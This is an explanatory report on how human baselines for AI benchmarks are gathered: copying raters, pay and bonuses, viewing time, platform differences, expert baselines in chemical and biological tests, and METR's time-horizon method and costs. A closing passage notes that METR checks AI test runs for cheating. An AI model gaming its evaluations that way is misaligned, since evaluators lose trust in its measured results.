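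Suppose raters compare pairs of AI answers, A and B, and A is better in half of the pairs. Honest raters pick the better answer 80% of the time, the chatbot picks it 70% of the time, and their mistakes are independent.

| | Two honest raters | Two raters copying the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Match on the same question | 68% | 100% |
| Match on two different questions | 50% | 50% |
| Correlated agreement score | 18 points | 50 points |
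| Match on different questions with the same chatbot answer | 53% | 100% |
| Adjusted score | 15 points | 0 points |

The copiers do far better than the honest raters under the older score. After the adjustment, the copiers score zero because they always give the same answer within a group. The honest raters lose only 3 points, because the chatbot's answers can explain part of their agreement.

The example assumes that the copiers' chatbot gives exactly the same answers as the evaluator's. But Zhang and colleagues found that repeated answers from one model still had something in common after this adjustment, so the assumptions behind their strongest guarantee failed. A weaker assumption generally held when the evaluator used the same model as the copiers. It requires that, beyond what the chatbot's answers explain, the answers of two people who work without a chatbot have more in common than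 those of two chatbot users, or of one person from each group. This assumption is enough to cover raters who simply copy or guess on some questions, but not more elaborate cheating.

The researchers tested the method by replacing some real raters with simulated cheaters. On 10,461 comparisons of chatbot answers, a randomly chosen real rater scored higher than a randomly chosen cheater 85% of the time, compared with 70% under correlated agreement. On labels for hateful, offensive and toxic comments, the gain was only one or two percentage points. Older methods also do well when few raters cheat or when cheaters use different chatbots, so the new method is most useful where many people rely on the same model.

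The method costs little beyond the chatbot's answers, as long as several people rate each item and each person rates many items. The researchers also assume that human judgment is the standard to aim for. If the chatbot is much more accurate than the raters, any remaining agreement among the raters may reflect a shared mistake, which the method would reward. It is therefore better suited to preferences than to factual questions, especially since the tests used GPT-4 and other older models.

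### Pay and wrongful rejection

An evaluator who suspects AI use has to decide whether to keep the response and whether to pay for it. Refusing payment needs stronger evidence than dropping the response, because a worker who is wrongly rejected loses the fee and has their approval rating damaged, while an evaluator who drops an honest answer loses only one data point. Xu and Malkin, like many researchers, admitted only workers with a rating above 98%, so two rejections in 100 submissions would be enough to exclude someone.

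Of the 44 researchers in Velutharambath and colleagues' survey who had noticed AI use, 17 rejected submissions and 17 blocked workers, while 13 took no action. Many had relied on writing style or speed, which are weak grounds for refusing to pay someone. Prolific tells researchers that signs of AI use alone are not a valid reason to reject a submission.

Sehgal and colleagues found that researchers paid for nearly all AI-assisted submissions, even when the study had banned AI. This leniency can leave workers who follow the rules earning less per hour than those who don't.

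The best compromise is probably to pay for suspicious work but exclude it from the main analysis, using a rule chosen in advance. Xu and Malkin paid everyone, including those they suspected. Paying for suspicious work costs little when AI use is rare. In the earlier example with 1,000 responses, refusing to pay for any of the 16 flagged ones would save 1.6% of the participant budget, and more than a third of that saving would come from honest workers. Refusing payment is easier to defend when the evidence is direct. For example, Xu and Malkin once saw pasted text that included the label of a ChatGPT button.

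Leaving out flagged responses can also bias the result if honest people with certain working habits or disabilities are flagged more often. Velutharambath and colleagues recommend analysing the data with and without the flagged responses. If the conclusion changes, the evaluator needs better evidence about who used AI before relying on either analysis.

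## How pay, time limits and recruitment change human scores

Evaluators call the work of drawing out a model's best performance elicitation. They may try several prompts, supply tools or let the model reason for longer, because a model tested with one careless prompt can score far below its ability. McCaslin and colleagues point out that people need elicitation too. Someone who is rushed, badly briefed or given little reason to try will score below their ability, so human scores can be too low even when no participant uses a chatbot.

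### Viewing time and question order

*HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much test conditions alone can change a human score. Its 153 participants completed 35,136 trials using 960 questions about images, drawn equally from ten benchmarks for vision-language models, which accept both pictures and text. Most participants came from Prolific, and 20 came to a laboratory. In the main experiment each question had two possible answers, so guessing would score 50%.

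The researchers varied how long people saw the image and whether they knew the question beforehand. Some images stayed up for 80 milliseconds, long enough to catch the gist of a scene but too short to look around it, and others stayed until the participant moved on. Every participant did all four combinations. The table gives the scores of the 100 people who did the main experiment online.

| Image on screen | Question appears | Human accuracy |
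|---|---|---|
| 80 milliseconds | Only after the image | 66.9% |
| 80 milliseconds | Before the image and again after | 68.7% |
| As long as the person likes | Only after the image | 75.8% |
| As long as the person likes | Before the image and again after | 81.0% |

People scored 14 points higher overall in the easiest condition than in the hardest, and 24 points higher on one benchmark, RealWorldQA. Kang and colleagues also ran 20 models on the same questions. Thirteen outscored people in the hardest condition but only six did in the easiest, so whether seven of those thirteen had passed "human level" depended entirely on how the people were tested.

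The 14-point range probably overstates the problem for ordinary benchmarks, since few evaluators would show people a picture for less than a tenth of a second. The two self-paced conditions are a more realistic comparison. They differ only in whether people knew what to look for. Knowing this raised scores by 5 points, which is still enough to reverse a close result.

Even in the easiest condition, people didn't do as well as they can. Participants could look for as long as they liked, but they typically looked for two or three seconds. They earned $14 an hour, and a bonus for correct answers might have kept them looking longer. They also couldn't zoom in. On one benchmark, where questions often depend on a small detail in a large image, the published human score is about 99%, while the best of the four conditions gave 61%. The comparison is rough because the published figure covers the full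 benchmark in its original format, but many of the details may have been too small to see. Kang and colleagues recommend showing the question first, letting participants decide how long to look, and allowing zoom wherever details matter.

A time limit can also change who is in the sample. Kang and colleagues rejected more than a fifth of the submissions to their main online study because the participants had not finished within 140 minutes. This lowered the human score if those participants were slow because they were careful, but may have raised it if they had stopped to do something else.

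Readers can rarely check any of this for other benchmarks. Kang and colleagues reviewed 101 papers that introduced image-question benchmarks and found that 52 had no human baseline. Another 28 reported a human score but not the number of people tested. Only one paper reported a time limit for its human participants, and only one reported the screen resolution. The human studies may still have been careful, and some authors only wanted to show that people could solve the tasks. However, a score collected for that purpose only weakly supports a later claim that a model is superhuman.

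### Pay and effort

Pay can change a human score by affecting who takes the job, how hard they work and how much they could gain by using AI. In many experiments on pay, researchers assign it at random after people have accepted the job. The groups then contain the same kinds of people, so any difference in scores comes from what people did after they started.

Ho, Suri and colleagues (2015), in *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, tested bonus pay with 1,000 MTurk workers, who searched an article for 20 planted spelling errors. The job advertised $0.50. After accepting it, some workers learned that everyone in their group would get an extra $1, and others that they would get it only if they found 75% of the errors that other workers had found. Either offer led workers to find about 1.3 more errors (6.5 percentage points) than workers who were offered no bonus. The accuracy bonus was cheaper,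 at an average total of $0.97 per worker instead of $1.50.

It is a little odd that unconditional money improved the work. Ho and colleagues think that workers worry about rejection, so that even flat pay feels conditional on doing a decent job. In their model, a worker chooses how good a job to do by weighing up:

expected gain = *p* × Pr(accepted) + *b* × Pr(bonus) − *c*

Here *p* is the base pay, *b* is the bonus and *c* is the cost of the worker's effort. Better work raises both probabilities, but it also raises *c*. With a higher *p*, the worker loses more if the work is rejected, and so takes more care.

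The researchers tested this idea by promising some workers their base pay if they found even one error. Without a bonus, workers given that promise found 1.5 fewer errors. The promise made no significant difference when workers could also earn a bonus for accuracy. Evaluators who pay everyone, including people they suspect of using AI, may therefore reduce effort if they announce this policy in advance, but they can guarantee the base pay and add a bonus to keep people trying.

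The bonus has to be large enough. In a follow-up, offering $0.05 on top of $0.50 did little or nothing, while each additional dollar was associated with about 1.4 more errors found. The target mattered less. Asking workers to find 25% or 75% of the errors gave similar improvements, although the result for 25% was only marginally significant. Asking for 100% produced no clear improvement, perhaps because some workers gave up.

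Extra pay didn't improve scores on some tasks. Workers transcribing short clips of heavily accented speech got 75.4% of the words right without a bonus, and none of three bonus schemes improved on that. They probably couldn't make out the other words however hard they tried. A low score on this task therefore mostly reflects ability, unlike a low score on proofreading, which partly reflects effort.

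Ho and colleagues suggest telling the two kinds of task apart by running a small pilot at flat pay and comparing the time people take with their accuracy. Each extra minute of proofreading was associated with 0.42 more errors found, but extra time on the speech clips was not associated with any improvement. This is only a correlation, and careful people may also be slower. The same pilot should also suggest where a tight time limit would reduce accuracy. *Incentive-Tuning* (2026), which reviews pay in studies of people making decisions with AI, likewise recommends testing bonuses in a pilot, because large ones don't reliably improve the work.

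Clear instructions may improve accuracy more than bonus pay does. In *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators*, Laux, Stephany and Liefgreen (2023) randomly assigned 307 people to label images under precise rules, incomplete rules or a vague general standard. Some people in each group could earn a £3 accuracy bonus on top of their base pay of £4.50. Precise rules raised accuracy by 14% compared with the vague standard, and the bonus raised it by 3%. People with both got about 87% of the labels right, but took 32% longer per image than people with neither.

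The wording of a bonus offer can also affect human scores. Madjiheurem, Sintsova and Pu (2016), in *Qualitative Framing of Financial Incentives*, described bonuses to crowdworkers in plain English instead of formulas. One version improved the labelling of emotions, but only on difficult items. Evaluators often spend days refining a model's prompt, so it isn't fair to compare the model with people who were given a single hasty set of instructions.

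### Who takes the job

Evaluators can't measure how pay affects who signs up if they randomly assign workers to pay levels only after the workers accept the job. Ho and colleagues note that if they had posted two identical jobs at different pay rates, most workers would have picked the better-paid one. For a second task, spotting differences between pictures, they therefore recruited a pool of workers first and invited each worker to only one version of the job.

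That design allows a rough test of the effect of advertised pay. One group saw an offer of $1.50, while another saw an offer of $0.50 and learned of an extra $1 only after accepting. The groups did not differ significantly in how many people finished or in their scores. Among people who had already agreed to be contacted, advertised pay seems to have had little effect on who took part.

The effect is probably larger on an open platform, where workers compare jobs. *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP* (2023) reports a survey in which the median MTurk worker wanted at least $12 an hour, so by their own account about half of these workers would turn down a job that paid less. But one worker explained that very high pay makes people rush to complete as many tasks as possible before others take them.

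In the same survey, 73% of workers said that bonuses make them try harder, and 49% said that higher ordinary pay does. Some said they only trust bonuses from requesters with a good reputation. Ho and colleagues' results only partly agree with the survey. On the picture task, the accuracy bonus worked better than the same amount given as flat pay, but on proofreading the two worked equally well.

### Pay and the temptation to use AI

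Ho and colleagues ran their experiments years before ChatGPT, so their bonuses could reward only workers' own effort. Today the same bonus would also reward a worker for pasting the article into a chatbot.

In terms of their model, a chatbot reduces the effort needed for good work and raises the chance of a bonus. Suppose a participant has a 30% chance of earning a $20 accuracy bonus alone and a 90% chance with a chatbot. Using the chatbot raises the expected bonus by $12 and saves time, while under flat pay it only saves time.

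There is little direct evidence for this argument about incentives. Sehgal and colleagues found more AI use in better-paid Prolific studies, but this is a correlation, and better-paid studies may set harder or longer tasks.

*Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* provides the closest randomised evidence. In the study, 200 people on Prolific wrote short stories and 400 wrote a sales pitch for a camera. Half of each group had an AI assistant and had to use it at least once. The researchers offered some participants a bonus for originality and others one for technical quality. Among participants with the assistant, those rewarded for originality copied less of its text into their final drafts.

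People can therefore use AI differently depending on what a bonus rewards. But the researchers allowed AI use and did not vary how much they paid, so the experiment can't show whether higher pay tempts people to break a ban. A bonus for correct answers on a benchmark is probably closer to the reward for quality than to the reward for originality, since a chatbot's answer will often earn it. Evaluators who can supervise participants have good reason to offer such a bonus. Flat pay is probably safer on a platform where nobody is watching and the questions are easy for a chatbot.

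### The choice of platform

Human scores can differ greatly between platforms even when the pay is the same. Douglas, Ewell and Brauer (2023), in *Data quality in online human-subjects research*, gave one survey to about 500 people from each of five sources. On MTurk, CloudResearch and Prolific, they paid each participant $0.96 and required at least 100 earlier surveys and an approval rating of at least 95%. Qualtrics, a survey company, set its own payments. The fifth group were students, who received course credit.

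Halfway through, participants watched a 75-second video. Later they had to pick out its description from three options, so guessing would score about 33%.

| Source | Recalled the video | High-quality respondents | Cost per high-quality respondent | Median surveys taken in the past year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTurk | 52.2% | 26.4% | $4.36 | 130 |
| CloudResearch | 81.8% | 62.0% | $2.00 | 800 |
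| Prolific | 83.5% | 67.9% | $1.90 | 170 |
| Qualtrics | 75.0% | 53.2% | $8.17 | 50 |
| Psychology students | 73.0% | 52.8% | $0 | 3 |

If the video question were a benchmark, its human baseline would be 52% on MTurk and 83% on Prolific. A model that scored 70% would be well above human level by the MTurk baseline and well below it by the Prolific one. The study appeared less than four months after ChatGPT's release, so chatbots can't explain much of the gap. Gordon and colleagues later found that the type of platform mattered more than AI use, which is consistent with this result.

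The "high-quality" column is harder to interpret. Douglas and colleagues required respondents to pass at least four of five attention checks, have a location that nobody else shared, and say at the end that their own data was good. Nearly half of the MTurk respondents shared a location with someone else, which may be a sign of fraud but is weak evidence about ability.

The CloudResearch participants were also MTurk workers, and CloudResearch had only filtered them, which suggests that most of the gap comes from screening rather than from the MTurk website itself. *Evaluating CloudResearch's Approved Group as a solution for problematic data quality* (Hauser, Moss and colleagues, 2022) reports that the company had assessed about 165,000 MTurk workers, approved about 100,000 and blocked the rest. Some of these authors work for CloudResearch, but Douglas and colleagues, who took no funding from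 any of the platforms, also found that the filtered workers did much better.

Strict screening may select people who take surveys almost as a job. The median CloudResearch participant had taken 40 surveys in the past week. Someone with that much practice has probably seen the standard attention checks and many well-known trick questions, and may do well on them for that reason alone. Researchers can reduce this problem by using new questions and asking participants whether they have seen the material before.

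Attention checks don't remove the differences between platforms. Cohen, Lempert and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing age differences in cognition, personality, and political orientation*, analysed 1,758 people from six platforms who had passed three simple checks in 2021. Three of the platforms were open marketplaces, where workers choose their own studies, and three were market-research panels, which invite their members. Adjusted for age and education, panel members' scores were about 11 percentage points lower than marketplace workers' on vocabulary and 7 points lower on a memory test. Prolific participants scored 7 points higher than MTurk workers on vocabulary, but not clearly higher on anything else.

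Every paid sample scored lower on vocabulary and memory than unpaid volunteers who had taken the same tests on a public website. People who seek out a cognitive test for fun are probably better at such tests than most, so the volunteers aren't a fair sample of the public either.

A platform with lower scores can still be the right choice. Cohen and colleagues cite earlier research in which panels gave lower-quality data but resembled the general population more closely. A panel's lower score could therefore be closer to how a typical adult would do, or it could mean that panel members paid less attention. Comparing platforms can't separate the two explanations, especially as the panels in this study set their own pay.

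Subject pools also change over time. Cohen and colleagues mention that Prolific's pool became demographically lopsided after July 2021, when a blogger recommended the site to an audience of mostly young women. Evaluators should therefore report the dates on which they collected a baseline.

Evaluators can avoid platforms by testing a group with known training. *An evidence-guided reinforcement learning method to improve psychiatric reasoning* (2026) used 300 senior medical students in the Chinese province of Shandong, all with formal training in psychiatry, who answered questions under supervision. Each of the 1,737 questions received six independent answers, an average of about 35 questions per student. The students came from one province and weren't yet doctors, so their score can't represent psychiatrists in general. But readers know exactly whose performance it describes, which isn't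 true of most baselines.

### Baselines in tests of dangerous capabilities

Developers often treat expert performance as a threshold in tests of chemical and biological knowledge, so a weak human baseline can affect how a company releases a model. Suppose experts would score 70% if they tried, but score 55% when bored and hurried. A model that scores 62% then wrongly appears to exceed expert level, and the developer may add restrictions that the evidence doesn't justify.

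STREAM, a reporting standard by McCaslin and colleagues, grades each part of a model report on two levels. A report earns partial credit for giving basic facts about the participants, their scores and the test conditions. For full credit, it must also give the recruitment method, the incentives, the statistical uncertainty and the time people actually spent on a typical question. The report has to disclose if all the experts came from one research group, or if they took a different version of the test from the model.

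The standard includes an invented example of good reporting. Fifteen experts with doctorates, recruited through professional networks and referrals, have up to eight hours. They earn $200 an hour, plus a bonus of $50, $100 or $200 depending on their score. They average 62%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 52% to 72%. Even this baseline is too imprecise to distinguish the experts' performance from that of an AI system that scored 58%.

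Its bonuses may also be too small to matter. An expert who used all eight hours would earn $1,600, and the top bonus would add only an eighth to that. In Ho and colleagues' proofreading task, a bonus worth a tenth of the base pay had little or no effect. The comparison is loose, because experts may care more about professional pride than crowdworkers do, but it is a reason to test the bonus before relying on it.

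A developer without a human baseline should explain why and offer another comparison, such as a score that a panel of specialists agrees would be worrying. Comparing a new model only with older ones is riskier, because each model can look like a small improvement on the last while the absolute level of capability becomes dangerous.

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations*, applied the STREAM standard to three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For its best-documented test, the o3 report at least partly met 11 of the 20 applicable criteria, compared with 11 of 23 for the Opus 4 report and 5 of 19 for the Gemini report. All three reviewers had helped to write STREAM. Low marks were to be expected because the companies had published their reports before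 the standard existed.

The Gemini report compared the model only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could not tell from it how the model compared with human experts. Reed and colleagues added published expert scores for the same six tests. Gemini beat the experts on three and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three.

Reed and colleagues disclose that one of those added comparisons was uneven. On a test of practical virology, Gemini had to pick one correct answer, while the experts had taken a harder version that asked for every correct answer. The format makes a large difference to scores. OpenAI's o1 and o3 both scored 59% on the easier version, but 35% and 44% on the harder one. In the HumanVQA study, human accuracy was 16 to 21 points lower with the original two to five answer options than with just two. Gemini's result against the virologists therefore looks better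 than it would have if both had taken the same version.

Reporting may have improved since then. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) lists human baselines among the details one developer gave in a later model report, but doesn't assess the baselines' quality.

Developers and outside testers still rely on such comparisons. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that writes many of these tests, assessed early versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026 and found that the model exceeded every expert score on its question-and-answer tests. Better pay or more time for the experts might have changed that result if the model led by 5 points, but probably not if it led by 30.

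## Expert time and baselines on long tasks

As AI systems take on longer projects, evaluators need more expert time for each comparison with people. An exam question may take an expert ten minutes, so an expert can answer dozens in a working day, but a week-long software project gives only one result, and no usable result if the expert gives up before finishing.

The best-documented case is METR, a research nonprofit that tests how well AI systems carry out work on their own. Its best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task that an AI system completes at a given success rate, usually 50%. Task length here means how long the task takes people, so METR has to find that out before it can calculate a time horizon.

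### From human times to a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They used 170 tasks, of which 97 came from HCAST, a collection of software tasks that take people between a minute and 30 hours. Seven were eight-hour research problems from another set, RE-Bench. The other 66 were very short tasks, such as identifying which of four files is a shell script, which takes about three seconds. A typical one-hour task is to write a program that converts data from one format to another, working out the rules from examples.

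People are timed as they attempt each task. METR drops the failed attempts and uses the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length, *t*. If one person finishes in two hours and another in eight, the geometric mean is the square root of 2 × 8, or four hours, while the ordinary average is five. The geometric mean gives less weight to a few very slow people, and Kwa and colleagues found that it predicted AI performance better.

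The AI system then attempts every task several times (eight in the original study), and a program scores each attempt. METR fits a curve to the results:

probability of success = σ(*β* × (log *h* − log *t*)), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*))

Here *h* is the system's time horizon and *β* sets how quickly its success rate falls as tasks get longer. When a task is exactly as long as the horizon, the two logarithms cancel and the probability is 50%.

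For a system with a two-hour horizon and a *β* of 0.86 (using natural logarithms), the curve gives an 80% chance of success on a 24-minute task and a 20% chance on a ten-hour one. That slope is typical, since Kwa and colleagues found that the length of task a system completes 80% of the time is four to six times shorter than its 50% horizon.

The 50% success rate is an average over tasks that vary a lot. GPT-5 has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. It always succeeded on about a third of tasks of roughly that length, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

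Any error in the human times directly affects the horizon. If METR's contractors had taken twice as long on every task, every AI system would have twice the horizon without being any more capable.

### How METR timed people

Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 human attempts totaling 2,529 hours. The shortest tasks took seconds each, so nearly all of that time went into 558 attempts on HCAST and RE-Bench, which averaged about four and a half hours each.

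METR hired professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of relevant experience on average. Most had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. They worked in the same computing environment as the AI systems, and METR recorded their screens and audio to prevent cheating. On HCAST, they could earn bonuses for succeeding and for finishing faster than other contractors.

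METR got 286 usable times from about 460 HCAST attempts, or 62%, after excluding failures and attempts with other problems, such as the use of forbidden AI tools. This share can differ from the success rate because it excludes anyone who reached the right answer with a chatbot's help. For planning, the share of usable attempts is more relevant, since the evaluator pays for every attempt.

In RE-Bench, contractors had eight hours to get the best score they could, and METR set the pass mark at the average score of people who had worked for seven to nine hours. The contractors were allowed to use AI tools, so Kwa and colleagues warn that the human scores may be too high. That would make the pass mark too strict and AI systems look worse than they are.

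METR staff also watched recordings of 50 attempts. On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people often spent between a quarter and three-quarters of the time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer, so a ten-minute task may contain only a few minutes of the work it is supposed to measure. This may help explain a later finding. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) report that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Outside that range, difficulty rises fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore a much smaller achievement than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

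The choice of expert affects measured time even more than the overhead does. METR gave contractors a few real problems from one of its own software projects and compared their times with those of the project's maintainers. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. One fix took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81. Another took a maintainer 20 minutes and a contractor 113, and the contractor's work still needed changes.

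METR therefore describes its task lengths as the time a new hire or freelancer would need. If the same ratio held for longer work, a 40-hour task on this scale would take someone who knew the project about two to eight hours. Hiring people who already know the material would be much cheaper, but few such people exist for any given project, and their times wouldn't be comparable with METR's existing ones.

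### Why people had a horizon of 1.5 hours

Kwa and colleagues also applied their method to the contractors, treating "a human" as if it were another AI system. The human horizon was about 1.5 hours, not the roughly eight one might expect given that METR paid contractors for up to eight hours per task.

The researchers think this is artificially low, mainly because of how they paid people. METR wanted as many successful attempts as possible, and its pay scheme gave contractors a reason to guess quickly or to give up early and move on to tasks where they expected to earn more. Suppose, with invented figures, that a contractor is stuck halfway through an eight-hour task. She thinks another four hours would give her a 30% chance of a $200 bonus, which works out to an expected $15 an hour. A new one-hour task with an 80% chance of $50 would give her an expected $40 an hour. It makes sense for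 her to switch, but METR would record the unfinished task as a failure. Other failures came from people who lacked the right expertise or stopped for unclear reasons, perhaps boredom.

The earlier experiments on bonus pay used a single short task, where workers who gave up had nothing better to switch to. With long tasks, an evaluator has to consider what else contractors could do with their time. A bonus that grows with the task's length, or a contract for one task only, would remove much of the incentive to quit. Dropping the speed bonus might also help, but people would have less reason to hurry, so measured times would probably rise.

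Dropping failed attempts also makes long tasks look shorter than they are. If half of the contractors would need 6 hours for a task and the other half 12, and everyone stops after 8, METR counts only the 6-hour times. Kwa and colleagues say this bias is worst on long tasks, where often fewer than half of the attempts succeeded. They therefore expect their figures to understate how difficult those tasks are, and so how capable the AI systems that complete them are.

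*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* proposes that METR use its contractors' failures instead of dropping them. METR would compare an AI system's success rate with the contractors' at each task length, and define the system's horizon as the longest task on which it is at least as reliable as they were. Horizons defined this way doubled every 1.9 months, compared with every 6.8 months for METR's 50% horizon over the same period.

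The proposal usefully compares AI with what people actually did, but the result depends heavily on how hard they tried. The discussion of *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* includes a check on this. If well-paid people did about twice as well as METR's contractors on the longest tasks, Claude Opus 4.5's horizon under the same definition would be 35.9 minutes, instead of the more than 800,000 years in the title. The estimated date at which AI reaches human level moved much less, from early to late 2026. Still, data that can support either horizon are too weak for this kind of comparison, and the obvious remedy would be to pay people more to attempt the tasks.

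### The 16-hour limit

METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that most of the tasks behind the original measurements took contractors eight hours or less. That was long enough in early 2025, when OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of 110 minutes, but the tasks' length became a problem within a year.

*Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) expanded METR's task set from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take at least eight hours from 14 to 31. The new selection alone raised GPT-5's horizon by 55% and lowered those of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57%. The doubling time of horizons since 2024 dropped from 109 days to 89.

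Real human times were also harder to get for the larger set. The original study used researchers' estimates for 21 tasks, about one in eight. Nguyen and Fithian report that METR typically had about four attempts per task in the larger set, but used an expert's figure for the 29% of tasks that lacked valid human times, for example because too few people had succeeded. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, writes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that guesses are more common among the long tasks, which matter most for the newest models.

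She gives the example of Claude Opus 4.6, whose estimated horizon was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. When a model succeeds on nearly everything in a test, evaluators have few failures from which to judge its limit, so small decisions in the analysis make more difference. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting a mistake in the curve fitting lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% but affected earlier ones less.

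On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, along with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. The notice doesn't cast doubt on the finding that these models can do tasks of several hours.

In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an *MIT Technology Review* report, the update adds tasks "estimated to take humans far longer" than the original ones, as well as more open-ended tasks that call for judgment.

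METR also uses "estimate" for measured human times, so the word doesn't establish that nobody attempted the new tasks. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report by The Information that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. How literally to take that "week" depends on whether contractors were timed on the tasks or the figure is partly a forecast, based on experts' judgment of how long contractors would need.

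Errors in such forecasts can distort a trend. SWE-bench Verified is a set of real programming problems for which engineers estimated how long a human would take. Kwa and colleagues found that the estimates for the easiest problems were too low, compared with the times METR's contractors took. Horizons based on the estimates doubled about every 70 days, whereas horizons based on METR's own tasks doubled every 143 days for models from 2024. Underestimating the time for easy problems shortens the horizons of older, weaker models more than those of newer, stronger ones, which makes progress look faster. Other differences between the two sets of tasks may also have contributed to the gap.

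### Errors in human times

METR's usual calculation treats each human completion time as exact, even when it comes from only two people or is a guess. A pseudonymous analyst, ErnestScribbler (2026), reran the calculation with this uncertainty included in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, which widened the confidence intervals for the time horizons by 14%. Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, because someone who works on a task for six hours without finishing needs more than six hours to complete it.

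An error shared by all the contractors makes a larger difference. If the contractors as a group were faster or slower than typical professionals by as much as individual contractors differ from each other, horizons would move by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A measured horizon of 40 hours could then correspond to anything from 17 to 92 hours.

Yet the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, because scaling every human time by the same factor doesn't affect it. If three successive models have horizons of 2, 4 and 8 hours, and every human time is too short by a factor of 2.3, the correct horizons are 4.6, 9.2 and 18.4 hours, which still double from each model to the next.

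This reassurance fails if the errors grow with task length. ErnestScribbler suggests that stronger contractors may have taken the harder tasks, which would cause such an error but can't be tested with the available data. For example, suppose horizons appear to rise from 1 hour to 16 over 20 months, which is four doublings at five months each. If the people who did the long tasks were twice as fast as those who did the short ones, the later horizon should be 32 hours on a consistent scale, which is five doublings at four months each. METR could check for this by having the same people do both long and short tasks.

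The human data are therefore good enough to support the claim that time horizons have grown exponentially, but they are much weaker evidence that a model has passed a fixed threshold, such as a 40-hour week. A safety policy that depends on such a threshold needs better data on how long tasks take people than a chart of the trend does.

### What a new baseline would cost

Suppose an evaluator wants to time three successful human attempts at each of 100 tasks, and each success takes 40 hours. If 62% of attempts succeed, as on HCAST, getting those 300 successes requires about 484 attempts. If failures take as long as successes, the attempts would total about 19,400 hours, nearly eight times what METR used in its original study. At $100 an hour, they would cost about $1.9 million.

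The general formula is:

hours = tasks × successes per task × task length × (1 + *f* × (1 − *q*) / *q*)

where *q* is the share of attempts that succeed and *f* is the length of a failed attempt as a fraction of a successful one. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption changed | Hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19,400 | $1.9 million |
| Failures take half as long as successes | 15,700 | $1.6 million |
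| 40% of attempts succeed | 30,000 | $3.0 million |
| One success per task | 6,500 | $0.6 million |
| Pay of $200 an hour | 19,400 | $3.9 million |
| Tasks take 8 hours | 3,900 | $0.4 million |
| Tasks take a working month (167 hours) | 80,800 | $8.1 million |

The 40% row is probably more accurate than the 62% row, because HCAST contained many short tasks and people succeeded less often on long ones. But failed attempts take less time when people give up early. If 40% of attempts succeed and failures take half as long as successes, the total is 21,000 hours, close to the original figure. None of these sums includes bonuses, writing the tasks or reviewing hundreds of week-long recordings.

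*We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* gives a similar estimate. Two human attempts at each of 50 tasks of 32 hours would take more than 3,200 hours and could easily cost over $1 million. That implies pay of more than $300 an hour. At that rate, the $1.9 million would rise to about $6 million. According to the same essay, many academics were shocked in 2024 that GPQA cost about $100,000.

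An evaluator can save a lot of expert time by collecting one success per task instead of three. A single person's time is a poor guide to how long a task usually takes, but the random errors largely cancel out across 100 tasks. If people's times typically differ by ErnestScribbler's factor of 2.3, the average over 100 tasks would be off by about 9% with one time per task, compared with 5% with three. Extra attempts at the same tasks improve the horizon estimate less than the same number of attempts at new tasks would, as long as new tasks are easy to write. They would still help evaluators spot a broken task or an unusually fast expert, but neither design corrects an error that all the experts share.

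Human times are also reusable. Nguyen and Fithian's analysis of METR's data covers 26 AI systems, all rated against the same human times. A $2 million baseline would be easier to justify if it could be used for years, but the pace of AI progress makes that unlikely. If horizons double every four months and evaluators want tasks to keep up, a 40-hour task would have to become a 320-hour one within a year, and a new set of the same size would take eight times as many human hours.

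### Who could do the work

Ordinary crowd workers have plenty of hours in total, since 19,400 hours would be less than 12 minutes for each of the roughly 100,000 MTurk workers whom CloudResearch had approved. But METR describes its tasks as units of work that people can't easily split into independent pieces, so 12 minutes from each worker couldn't be combined to time a 40-hour project.

The same difficulty arises with experts. Even if the 100 long tasks attracted nearly 1,000 experts, as many as *Humanity's Last Exam* did, an equal share of the work would be about 19 hours, or half a task. In practice, about half of the experts would have to give up a full working week, and the rest would do nothing. Each task also needs about five different people to produce three successes, since nobody can attempt a task afresh twice, and each person must know the relevant field.

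If, for illustration, one in 200 of those 100,000 workers had the skills and one in ten of the skilled workers would accept a week-long job, 50 people would be available. They would need almost ten weeks to finish the baseline working full time, or about nine months if other jobs left them only ten hours a week. In nine months, horizons that double every four months would grow nearly fivefold, so the baseline would be out of date as a test of the newest systems soon after it was finished.

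More money can shorten this by attracting more people, but a month-long task takes at least a month however many experts the evaluator hires. Testing the AI systems is much quicker. METR says its roughly 1,000 runs for a new model could in theory finish in about a day, although the whole process usually takes one or two weeks because runs break and people have to check for cheating.

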